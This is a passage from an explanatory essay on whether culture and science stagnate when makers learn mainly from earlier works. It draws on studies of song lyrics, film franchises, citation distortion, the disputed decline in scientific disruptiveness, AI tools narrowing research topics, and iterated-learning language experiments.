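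In *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive*, Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues (2024) analyzed 353,320 English lyrics from 1970 to 2020. The share of repeated lines rose in all five genres they studied, about four times as steeply in rap as in country. But the trend is small compared with the differences between individual songs. Their models, which combined many features of a lyric, accounted for about 33% of the variation in release year for rap, but only 8% for pop and 7% for rock. An *Author Correction* later replaced the paper's passage on vocabulary and rhyme, so the finding about repeated lines is safer to cite.

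Neither result shows that songs have become more alike, because simple songs can still differ from each other. To detect a loss of diversity, one has to compare songs with each other. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) compares the lyrics of songs at a prominent Italian song festival and reports that those from the same year have grown more similar over time. This is direct evidence of narrowing, but the organizers choose the entries, so the cause could be their taste rather than the songwriters' habits.

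In *Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science*, Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2025) measured how much the steps from note to note vary within each of about 20,000 digital scores from nearly four centuries. Classical music became simpler over time, while jazz grew more complex at first and then simpler. Pop, rock and hip-hop stayed at roughly the same level of complexity. The paper links simplification to streaming platforms and easier access to composing, but it didn't test either cause. Classical music also began to simplify long before the internet, so its decline is poor evidence that streaming is responsible.

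None of these measurements shows whether pop got better or worse. Psychologists who study taste often find that people like music of medium complexity best, so simplifying a melody could improve it or make it worse, depending on how complex it was to begin with. Chart positions show what people bought, and critics' lists show what critics admired.

### Plots and franchises

For films, too, the answer depends on what one counts. Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, used the keywords that visitors to the Internet Movie Database attach to films, such as "father-son-relationship" or "tied-to-a-chair". The data covered 21,583 US films from 1929 to 1998. Let n be the number of films released so far, including the new one, and p the share of them that carry a given keyword. The keyword's novelty is then

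−log p / log n.

A keyword scores 0 if every film has it and 1 if no earlier film had it. A keyword shared by 100 of 10,000 films scores 0.5. A film's novelty is the average of its keywords' scores.

Typical novelty fell slightly between 1929 and 1945, rose in the 1960s, and otherwise changed little. In every decade the most common score was between 0.53 and 0.63. Pairs of keywords scored far higher, around 0.9, so filmmakers got much of their novelty by combining familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, as Azuma described for anime characters. Among 1,680 films with financial data, average revenue rose with novelty over most of the range, although novelty scores predicted the revenue of individual films very poorly.

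The period Sreenivasan studied ends before the rise of the modern franchise, and a keyword score could also miss that rise, because a sequel that sends the same hero to Antarctica gains novelty from the new setting. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni counted franchise films directly in *Pop culture has become an oligopoly*. He took the 20 top-grossing films of each year since 1977 and marked those that were sequels, prequels, remakes, spin-offs or part of a shared fictional universe. Until 2000 they made up about a quarter of the list. Since 2010 they have made up more than half of it every year, and nearly all of it in the most recent years he counted.

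Newer counts show similar results, though their definitions differ. The trade publication Verdict found that remakes and sequels took an average of two of each year's top ten places in the 1980s and seven between 2010 and 2024. UVA Today's *Why Are Movie Reboots So Successful?* reports that the ten most successful films of 2024 all came from existing properties, as did eight of the top ten partway through 2025. That count includes adaptations from other media, such as *A Minecraft Movie*, which Mastroianni's rule would treat as original.

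His rule is better for deciding whether film feeds on itself, because a film based on a novel or a game brings in material that no earlier film contained, while a sequel doesn't. The broader definition, which counts adaptations too, makes the past look less original than people remember. *The Godfather* and *Jaws* each led the box office in their year, and both came from bestselling novels. Even the narrow count measures only where a story came from, not how good it is. Shakespeare took most of his plots from existing plays, poems and histories.

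Mastroianni found similar patterns in other media. Since 2000, about a third of the 30 most-watched US television shows have been spin-offs of others on the list or extra broadcasts of the same show. Since 2005, franchises have supplied more than three quarters of the 20 bestselling video games every year. He also cites the data scientist Azhad Syed, who found that fewer artists reach the Hot 100 and each has more hits. Changes in Billboard's rules explain some of this, because the chart now counts streams, so a star's new album can put a dozen songs on it in one week. Mastroianni argues that average quality is about what it was but variety has shrunk.

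His figures describe only the top of the market, which most films never reach. *Examining The Franchise Economy*, an analysis of films that played in more than 500 US theaters at once, found that originals still reach cinemas but earn much less. The share of originals that grossed under $15 million grew from 30% to 67% by 2021–25. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence of a loss of variety in what large audiences pay to see than of filmmakers running out of ideas.

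### Money and crowded markets

To judge whether popular culture declined because its makers learned only from popular culture, we would want to know what they watched and listened to, but none of these studies recorded it. Simon Reynolds pointed to the vast online archive of old recordings, which makes imitation easy, but it also gives a musician in Ohio access to Ethiopian jazz. In the copying model, keeping old works slows the loss of diversity.

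A more direct explanation for the franchises is commercial. A studio that spends $200 million on a film wants an audience that already knows the title. In UC San Diego Today's *Sequels, Reboots, Franchises, Oh My! Why Does Pop Culture Feel So Unoriginal?*, the media scholar Andrew deWaard blames hedge funds, private equity firms and other investors for the recycling. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *Blank Space*, Marx also blames the pursuit of profit, along with critics who learned to appreciate pop as a well-made product. Charts can strengthen the effect. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) notes that the industry uses them as market information and that they also shape the music it makes.

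Sreenivasan's data give some support to the market explanation. In the 1930s and early 1940s, the big Hollywood studios sold films to theaters in packages, so even a dull film was almost certain to be shown. Novelty gradually fell in those years and rose in the 1960s, after the studio system had broken up. But television and political upheaval had also arrived by then, so one can't attribute the rise to the change in the market alone.

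The record business fits less well with the idea that music becomes more uniform as companies merge. The diversity of the Hot 100 was approaching its peak in 1998, when Universal bought PolyGram, leaving five major record companies.

Another possibility is that people have too much to choose from. Mastroianni suggests that people faced with a million films fall back on names they know. *The curse of plenty* connects his figures to crowding in general and extends the argument to science. Varnum, Krems and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on song lyrics in *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?* They examined 14,661 songs from 1958 to 2016 and found that lyrics on the US charts were simpler in years when musicians released more new songs. The link held when they allowed for other changes in society, such as wealth and individualism. It is still only a correlation, and both lyrical simplicity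 and the number of new songs rose over the same decades. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could offer people a choice among ten songs or a thousand and see whether having more options pushes them toward the simple and familiar.

A reader who commented on Mastroianni's essay suggested that viewers who want unusual films may have moved to streaming services, leaving cinemas to people who like franchises. In that case the box office would become more repetitive even if nobody's taste had changed. Researchers could test this by counting cinema and home viewing together.

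### Where's today's Beethoven?

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks why nobody has surpassed Beethoven when far more people now have the education and tools to compose. Perhaps some past societies were better at fostering genius, or perhaps critics are biased toward old work. Karnofsky prefers a third explanation, which he calls "innovation as mining" and applies to both art and science. He argues that ideas get harder to find because earlier people already found the easy ones.

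It is obvious why ideas would get harder to find in physics, where nobody can discover Newton's laws again, but less obvious why they would in music. Karnofsky, in *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, argues that people enjoy a work partly for how it differs from others they know. A film that copied *Star Wars* with small improvements would please them less than the original did. Each admired work therefore rules out a few things a later artist might have done, and the options shrink as classics accumulate. This is a modern version of Edward Young's worry that great authors leave less room for their successors.

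Karnofsky supports the idea with counts of artists and works that critics admire. For the years from 1400 to 1950, he found no clear decline in the number of acclaimed figures in art, literature and music, even per person. A decline appears only after he divides by his estimate of how many people had the education and health to compete. For recent decades, he used lists of the best films, albums, television shows and games. The number of acclaimed films and albums fell, but the number of acclaimed television shows and games rose soon afterward, which might mean talented people moved to those media. He calls his population adjustments for this period especially suspect.

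How critics make lists could produce the same pattern. If they choose about as many works from each decade, acclaim per artist must fall as the number of artists grows. Karnofsky later gave critics' habits more weight, writing in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"* that he had undersold the possibility of bias toward the past. *Is the Internet Making Culture Worse?*, Asterisk's review of Marx's book, argues that criticism itself has declined, which might be why culture seems to be stagnating.

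Even if Karnofsky is right about great art, his argument explains franchises poorly. He says that ideas may not get harder to find for an artist who wants only commercial success, because a mass audience doesn't know the older works or doesn't mind the resemblance. The effect he describes should therefore be weakest at the box office, where the evidence of recycling is strongest.

Karnofsky suggests two experiments. In one, people would compare acclaimed old works with less acclaimed modern ones in the same style, without knowing which is which. If they liked the modern ones as much, the reputation of the old works would be partly due to their age. In the other, researchers would tell half the participants that song A influenced song B, and the other half that B influenced A. Karnofsky's theory predicts that either song will get lower ratings when people believe it came second.

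To find out whether self-reference matters, researchers would have to study the makers. They could compare songwriters or directors with similar budgets, some of whom draw mainly on their own genre and others on outside material, and see whose work differs more from what came before. The comparison should include failures. If a narrow education is the problem, low-budget and obscure works should also have become more alike, whereas commercial caution should mostly affect expensive ones.

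### Sampling in hip-hop

Hip-hop producers often use pieces of old recordings directly, so the genre is a difficult case for the view that reuse makes a medium stale. In the South Bronx in the 1970s, DJs alternated between two copies of a record to extend its drum break while a partner talked and rhymed over it. Producers later did the same with samplers, machines that record and replay snippets of sound.

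Flexer traces one line of this borrowing from the Jamaican producer Lee Perry, a pioneer of remixing and sampling, to the New York group Wu-Tang Clan. Perry released *Kung Fu Meets the Dragon* in 1975, with sound effects that refer to the soundtrack of *Enter the Dragon*. Wu-Tang Clan used many of his production tricks on *Enter the Wu-Tang (36 Chambers)* in 1993, along with ideas and imagery from kung fu films. The album is full of older material, much of it new to American pop.

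In the data of Mauch and colleagues, songs with no identifiable chords were rare in the charts of the 1960s and 1970s and peaked in 1993 as rap spread. Rap and related styles grew from almost nothing before the mid-1980s into the largest group on the chart, which raised the chart's diversity again after its low in 1986. Mastroianni, by contrast, sees sampling as a way of turning songs into franchises. Both views can be true, since a producer can loop two seconds of a forgotten funk record or the whole chorus of a famous hit.

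Mauch and colleagues didn't record which songs contained samples, so their data can't separate the effect of sampling from that of rapping or drum machines. An American court case offers a way to do so. In December 1991 a judge ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using part of a Gilbert O'Sullivan song without permission. Record companies then began to insist on a license for every sample, so albums built from dozens of them became very expensive. If reuse makes music stale, rap producers who cut back on samples after the ruling should have made more varied records than before.

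## Scientific papers that build on papers

Unlike songwriters and film directors, scientists normally list the earlier works they used, so researchers can follow a claim from one paper to the next and see what it was originally based on. Scientists can also test claims by experiment, a defense that pop music lacks, but an experiment can correct a literature only if later authors take notice of it.

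### How a guess became a fact

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages the muscles. By the 2000s, many papers stated that beta-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated how specialists came to believe this. He collected the English-language papers on the claim from PubMed, a medical database, and recorded which papers each one cited about it.

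He found 242 papers and 675 citations. He also counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. 220,553 paths supported the claim and 28 opposed it. Paths multiply quickly. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 paths from the papers to the experiments. The path count therefore reflects how often people repeated the claim, not how much evidence there was.

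The evidence for the claim was thin. Four widely cited papers reported finding the protein or related molecules in patients' muscle, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data. None included a count of affected fibers. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibers in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers. Two more came from the same laboratory as the four supporting papers and reported that some of the molecules also appear in other muscle diseases whenever muscle regenerates.

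The four supporting papers received 94% of later citations to these experiments, and the six critical papers received 6%. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data. Even the laboratory that had produced some of that data did not cite one of its own critical papers, though it cited other experiments on beta-amyloid 104 times.

Review articles, which summarize a field without reporting new experiments, accounted for most of the rest. Four reviews by a single research group lie on 95% of the paths. A newcomer who started from one of them would find the supporting experiments but probably not the others. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold and the number of supporting paths grew 777-fold.

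The claim also grew stronger as authors repeated it. One early paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Some authors reversed a result. One study had found no beta-amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three papers cited it as support for the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 citation paths.

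Greenberg then obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found biased or invented support for the claim in eight. Grants determine which experiments researchers do, so a belief already accepted in a literature can influence what new evidence enters it.

Greenberg chose this one claim, so his study can't show how common the problem is, and he didn't test whether the claim is true. Whether the inflammation or the deposits come first was still disputed six years later, when *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues, 2015) argued that inflammation does. Greenberg did test whether selective citation was enough to explain the claim's authority. He simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five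 of the six neglected papers then became authorities alongside the supporting ones.

Unlike the lost works in the copying model, the six papers could still be found in PubMed, but they had almost no influence on what people wrote next. Greenberg suggests that negative results are especially likely to be neglected, since there's little more to write about something that an experiment didn't find. He also thinks the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over what they know themselves. An author who trusts colleagues' reviews is behaving sensibly, but repeats the belief without adding a new observation.

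### Has science become less disruptive?

Citations can also show whether a whole field keeps returning to the same earlier work. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption index, or CD index, to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The index is based on the idea that a really new paper makes its own sources less relevant, so later authors cite the paper instead of those sources.

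For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R).

If 10 later papers cite only the paper in question, 5 cite it together with its references, and 5 cite only its references, the index is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. The highest possible score is 1, and a paper that everyone cites along with its sources scores −1. Counting citations over five years, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 method for calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22 because it made earlier theorems more useful. Both were Nobel-winning work, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is bad or unimportant.

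Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar drop from 1980. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, stresses that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature. The 2023 study also found that scientists were citing older and less varied papers, and more of their own. Papers with these citation patterns tended to have lower scores. These findings resemble Miyazaki's complaint about animators.

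The numbers may be wrong, however. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a paper's score can be inflated when the database has lost its reference list. In the example above, all 15 papers that cite the paper would then count as citing it alone, and none would count as citing its references, so the score would jump from 0.25 to 1. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published charts of the scores, but the averages included them. Without them, the decline for papers almost vanished, and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

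Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents of 100 randomly chosen papers that a second, open database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have references. Such gaps are more common in older records, which can make science look less and less disruptive over time. The 2023 study also left out citations to patents published before 1976, according to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, so many patents from the early 1980s seemed not to build on earlier ones.

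The original team replied in Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They argued that the open database was a poor test because, among the items in the critics' sample that they could match to other records, a fifth weren't research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 study, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. Some papers without references are landmarks, such as the one that introduced quantum entanglement, so deleting every paper without references removes real disruption along with the errors.

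Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own statistical model, which separates out papers with no recorded references, on the Web of Science data. The score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the raw averages had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the remaining drop is only about a fifth of the widely reported decline. It is statistically significant, as expected in a sample of more than 20 million papers. Both sides can be right, since missing references might account for most of the original decline but not all of it.

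*Nature* published the critique and the reply on August 12, 2026. The final version of the critique has a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Vincent Ginis, who led the work there, still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

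Another difficulty is the growing number of citations, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. A paper that cites 60 earlier works is more likely than one that cites 15 to include something from another paper's reference list, and each overlap lowers the index. The Economist reports that their reanalysis suggests disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure altogether.

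Those who argue that disruptiveness has declined cite more than 100 studies that found a decline, but many of these compute similar indices from overlapping databases, so they can share the same errors. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, even includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, on the grounds that their corrected model still shows a fall. Studies that don't depend on the index are more useful. The inventory describes one by Kedrick and colleagues, which covered 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences and found that the turnover of core concepts fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016. This modest slowdown in one kind of change is much easier to believe than the disappearance of disruptive physics.

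### Crowded fields and harder ideas

Scientists could keep returning to the same papers because their field has too many to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that in fields that publish many papers each year, new papers rarely become highly cited, and the few that do don't get there by gradually gaining readers. They argue that a large field can get stuck with its existing canon because scientists faced with so many new papers fall back on the ones everyone already knows. Mastroianni offered much the same explanation for film franchises.

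In the copying model, by contrast, size protects variety, but only because makers choose at random. Readers with limited time don't choose that way, so a field can double its output without doubling the number of ideas its readers discuss. But fields also grow as they age, and age could matter more than size. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that a young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, the canon is a sign that the field found something worth pursuing.

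Economists have a rival explanation for slow progress, which is that each advance takes more research effort than the last, regardless of what scientists read. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity per researcher across other industries, products and firms.

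Chip design is one of the research fields least like a closed loop, because engineers build each design and find out whether it works. If research productivity falls even there, a lack of real-world testing can't be the general cause. Karnofsky's mining argument, that the easy improvements come first, fits better. Bloom and colleagues arguably understate progress by counting every doubling as the same amount, although each adds far more components than the last. Even so, their result is a reason to check whether the problems got harder before blaming a slowdown on inward-looking scientists.

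Park, Leahey and Funk argued in 2023 that harder problems were an unlikely cause of the decline, because it looked so similar in every field and fields were unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same rate. The dispute over missing references badly weakens this argument. If databases recorded references more completely over time in every subject, that would also produce a uniform decline.

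### AI and the range of topics

AI could widen the range of questions scientists can study or make the popular ones even more attractive. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that use AI methods, and checked it against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 such papers.

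Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Productive scientists may be quicker to take up new tools, but the advantage in output and citations persisted among scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how wide an area was covered by equal-sized batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't. The AI batches typically covered 4.63% less. The researchers found that where scientists adopted AI had almost no connection to popularity or funding priorities, but did depend on the availability of data. Scientists use AI where data is plentiful and leave behind questions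 for which it is scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

Later papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than usual. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on one popular problem without building on each other's results. Some pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were very close in subject, which suggests duplicated work.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole didn't become 4.63% narrower. The most common methods include older statistical techniques and neural networks that scientists apply to their own measurements, so the finding isn't mostly about chatbots. Scientists still add new data, but disproportionately from areas where people have already measured a lot. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the narrowing.

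*When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found less topical diversity in AI-based research, along with more citations and a higher rate of retractions. The retractions raise a separate worry about accuracy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a contrasting result from Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. A tool that supplies missing data can send scientists to neglected subjects, as one would expect if the availability of data determines what they study.

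Language models that propose research ideas are a more direct case of papers feeding on papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five language models and five agent frameworks, which are programs that organize a model's work into steps. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same research area, and stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human papers reported completed, published research, while the AI ideas were only proposals. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats this kind of narrowing as a property of current tools, and suggests that more capable systems might offset it by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. Repeating Tang and Yang's comparison with newer models and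 explicit instructions to vary could test that.

### Where experiments don't reach

An experiment provides both kinds of grounding. A muscle biopsy gives a scientist an observation that nobody could have copied from an earlier paper, and it can contradict what earlier papers claim. Replication, in which other people repeat an experiment, guards against the chance that the first team made a mistake or got lucky. The three independent laboratories in Greenberg's case did roughly this when they looked for the protein and found little or none. In a literature made only of texts, writers can compare one statement with another but can't find out that all of them are wrong.

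Yet a failed replication reaches most scientists as another paper, and has to compete for attention with the claim it contradicts. A computer can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof, but no such program checks whether the claims in a review are supported before a doctor reads them. *Micropublications*, which proposes a format for linking scientific claims to their evidence, notes that a prominent account of the reproducibility problem blamed selective use of data and poor descriptions of methods, but left out distorted citation. Better experiments would fix the first two problems, but wouldn't have helped the six papers on myositis, which people overlooked for reasons unrelated to their experiments.

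Even when correction works, it can be slow. Holst and colleagues submitted their critique to *Nature* in 2023 and waited almost three years for publication. By then other papers had cited the original study more than 1,000 times. The plotting software's maintainers had fixed its bug within a few months.

Even perfect replication would protect only the accuracy of findings. Specialists could use it to check whether beta-amyloid builds up in muscle, but not whether too many of them were studying beta-amyloid. Funders and scientists choose topics before an experiment begins, largely based on what they have read. A funder could test how much this matters by setting aside some grants for questions with little existing literature, awarding them by lottery among sound proposals, and comparing what the winners and losers go on to study.

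## Invented languages passed from learner to learner

Psychologists can come close to a closed loop by having people in a laboratory learn only from one another. Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, published the first experiments of this kind in 1932 and called the method serial reproduction. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second person did the same with the first person's version, and so on. His best-known story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his English readers found strange. As they passed it on, it became shorter and more conventional, and the ghosts tended to drop out.

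Bartlett concluded that a story passed along a chain of readers gradually shifts toward what they already expect. This is plausible but hard to check with a folk tale. Nobody had measured the readers' expectations beforehand, so almost any change could count as a shift toward them.

Monica Tamariz and Simon Kirby later ran chains with abstract drawings, an experiment Kirby (2017) describes in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. Each participant copied the previous participant's drawing. Some could look at it throughout, while others lost sight of it as soon as they began to draw. Both groups made mistakes that changed the drawings, but only the drawings made from memory became steadily simpler, judging by how far software could compress the scans. Copying with the previous drawing in view did not cause the steady loss that Leonardo expected.

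### An alien language

A language is a better test case than a story or a drawing because one can measure how well it works. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) studied iterated learning, in which each person learns a behavior from someone who learned it the same way. They asked students to learn an "alien" language with words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red that moved sideways, bounced or spiraled. A computer generated the first set of words at random, each two to four syllables long, so similar pictures did not have similar words.

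Each student studied 14 of the pictures with their words and then typed a word for each of the 27. Those 27 answers became the language for the next student, who studied a new random selection of 14. There were four chains of ten students, and each chain began with its own random language. The students didn't know that their answers would be passed on. They thought they were reproducing the language as well as they could, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never studied.

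The words formed a closed loop because each student's answers replaced the previous version and nobody could look up an older one. But the pictures came from outside the loop and never changed.

The first student in a chain could not have known the words for the 13 missing pictures. Yet toward the end of some chains, students reproduced their predecessor's whole language without mistakes, including the words they had never seen. The languages had become easy to learn, largely because they had lost most of their words. After ten students, the languages in the four chains had 2, 4, 5 and 4 different words left.

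In the copying model, 27 words copied at random would also dwindle to about five after ten generations, so the loss of words alone is not evidence about the students' minds. But random copying would scatter the surviving words over unrelated pictures, and a student who had seen 14 of the pictures could not have guessed the words for the rest. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved sideways and *poi* anything that spiraled, with three more words for bouncing squares, circles and triangles. Anyone who noticed the pattern could name all 27 pictures. The words in all four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colors, and one student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens."

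The language became much worse for communication. Suppose a speaker names one of the 27 pictures and a listener who knows the language has to guess which one. If every picture has its own word, the listener is always right. If the language has only two words, the listener is right 2 times in 27 on average, or about 7%, and with five words about 19%. The random starting language would have scored 100% if people could have learned it, but nobody could learn it from half of its words.

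### What kept the languages useful

Kirby and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one change. If a student used the same word for several pictures, the computer kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next student's training set, so that student saw the word with only one meaning. The students couldn't have known about this filter, and their instructions were essentially the same as before.

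The number of different words fell much less with the filter than without it:

| Chain | Start | After 1 student | After 5 students | After 10 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, chain 1 | 27 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| No filter, chain 2 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| No filter, chain 3 | 27 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| No filter, chain 4 | 27 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Filter, chain 1 | 27 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Filter, chain 2 | 27 | 26 | 16 | 12 |
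| Filter, chain 3 | 27 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Filter, chain 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 23 |

The languages still became easier to learn, but in a different way. In one, each word had a part for color, a part for shape and a part for movement, so a student could learn nine parts and a rule for combining them instead of 27 separate words. The one irregular word was *renana*, for a bouncing red circle. Structure in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts is called compositional, and all human languages have it.

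The filter is a simple case of selection. It removed ambiguous words but didn't produce any new ones, so the structure must have come from the students. Similar students had simplified the language by merging meanings when there was no filter, but with merging blocked, these students reused parts of words instead. Even so, every filtered chain ended with fewer words than it started with. By the guessing test, a listener using the final languages would find the right picture between 44% and 85% of the time.

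The filter may have worked so well because the pictures already came sorted by shape, color and movement. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, instead used randomly drawn triangles, of which about six million billion are possible. Without any pressure to keep words apart, 48 labels shrank to six or seven in three chains, and in the fourth, participants ended up calling every triangle *mika*. The researchers then limited participants to three uses of any word among the labels passed to the next person. This preserved more words but was not enough to make the languages orderly. The words did not develop meaningful parts, and the average copying error fell only from 80% to 66%.

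In a third experiment by Carr and colleagues, two people learned the same language and then used it to communicate. One typed a word for a triangle, and the other had to find that triangle among six. Parts of words now began to carry meaning, though less neatly than in the filtered languages.

Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, had already replaced the filter with a communication game of this kind. The pictures combined three shapes with four textures. After each pair played, the next pair received the words that one of them had used. The languages developed prefixes for shape and suffixes for texture, or the reverse. The game provided grounding because a partner who picked the wrong picture gave the speaker evidence that a word had failed.

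But feedback alone did not produce the structure. In another condition, the same two people kept playing with each other, and no newcomers had to learn the language. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) describe these pairs as having a separate word for each picture, but the words for pictures that shared features had no parts in common. Two people can memorize twelve arbitrary words and have little reason to change them, whereas a newcomer who learns from incomplete examples benefits from a pattern. Unlike the copiers in Leonardo's history, the new learners here made their medium more orderly, and the need to communicate kept them from simplifying it too far. Larger groups might behave differently, since each member has to agree on words with more people.

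### Were the students just speaking English?

The participants all already spoke a language with meaningful parts, so they may have imposed its structure on the alien words. Kirby and colleagues answer that similar students produced quite different kinds of language with and without the filter. Knowing English therefore doesn't explain the difference by itself, but the students could still have drawn on it once merging words stopped working.

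A computer simulation in the 2015 study avoids the problem because, according to Kirby, its artificial learners had no native language and only a general preference for languages that a short set of rules can describe. When they learned from each other but didn't communicate, they ended up with one word for everything. When they communicated but no new learners arrived, they kept a separate word for each meaning. Compositional languages developed only when they communicated and new learners arrived. The experiments with students gave the same results, so a general preference for simplicity is enough to produce them, although the students may also have relied on something else.

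Arnon and Kirby (2024), in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, removed meaning from the task. They analyzed six chains of ten people who played a memory game with colored lights. Each player watched 60 sequences and tried to repeat each one, and their attempts became the next player's sequences. The first sequences were random and twelve lights long. Over the generations, players made fewer mistakes, and certain short runs of colors began to recur across sequences like words in sentences. A few of these runs became very common while others stayed rare, which is closer to how often words occur in real languages. As far as the players knew, they were copying one sequence at a time, not creating a system.

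Something similar happened outside the laboratory in Nicaragua, where deaf children who had improvised gestures at home came together in a school and began to agree on shared signs. Kirby explains that later groups of children learned these conventions and changed them. For example, they began to use separate signs for how something moves and where it goes, whereas people who improvise a gesture usually show both at once. The children had things to talk about and people to talk to, so their language was not a closed loop. But their case shows that learners can add structure that was missing from the language they learned.

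### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically what a chain does in the long run. Their learners are Bayesian, which means that they start with a probability for each possible language, called a prior, and adjust it by the rules of probability as they hear sentences. Each learner then picks a language at random according to the adjusted probabilities and uses it to produce sentences for the next. If all the learners have the same prior, the chance that a distant learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain started with.

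Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and learners give A a prior probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Each learner hears one sentence, which fits the speaker's language 90% of the time and the other language 10% of the time. The probability of A after a sentence that fits A is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973.

After a sentence that fits B, it is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308.

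If the speaker uses A, the learner hears a sentence that fits A nine times in ten, so the chance that the learner also ends up with A is 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. If the speaker uses B, the chance that the learner switches to A is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. Let s be the long-run share of learners who speak A. It must stay the same from one generation to the next, so

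s = 0.906s + 0.374(1 − s),

which gives s = 0.8, exactly the prior.

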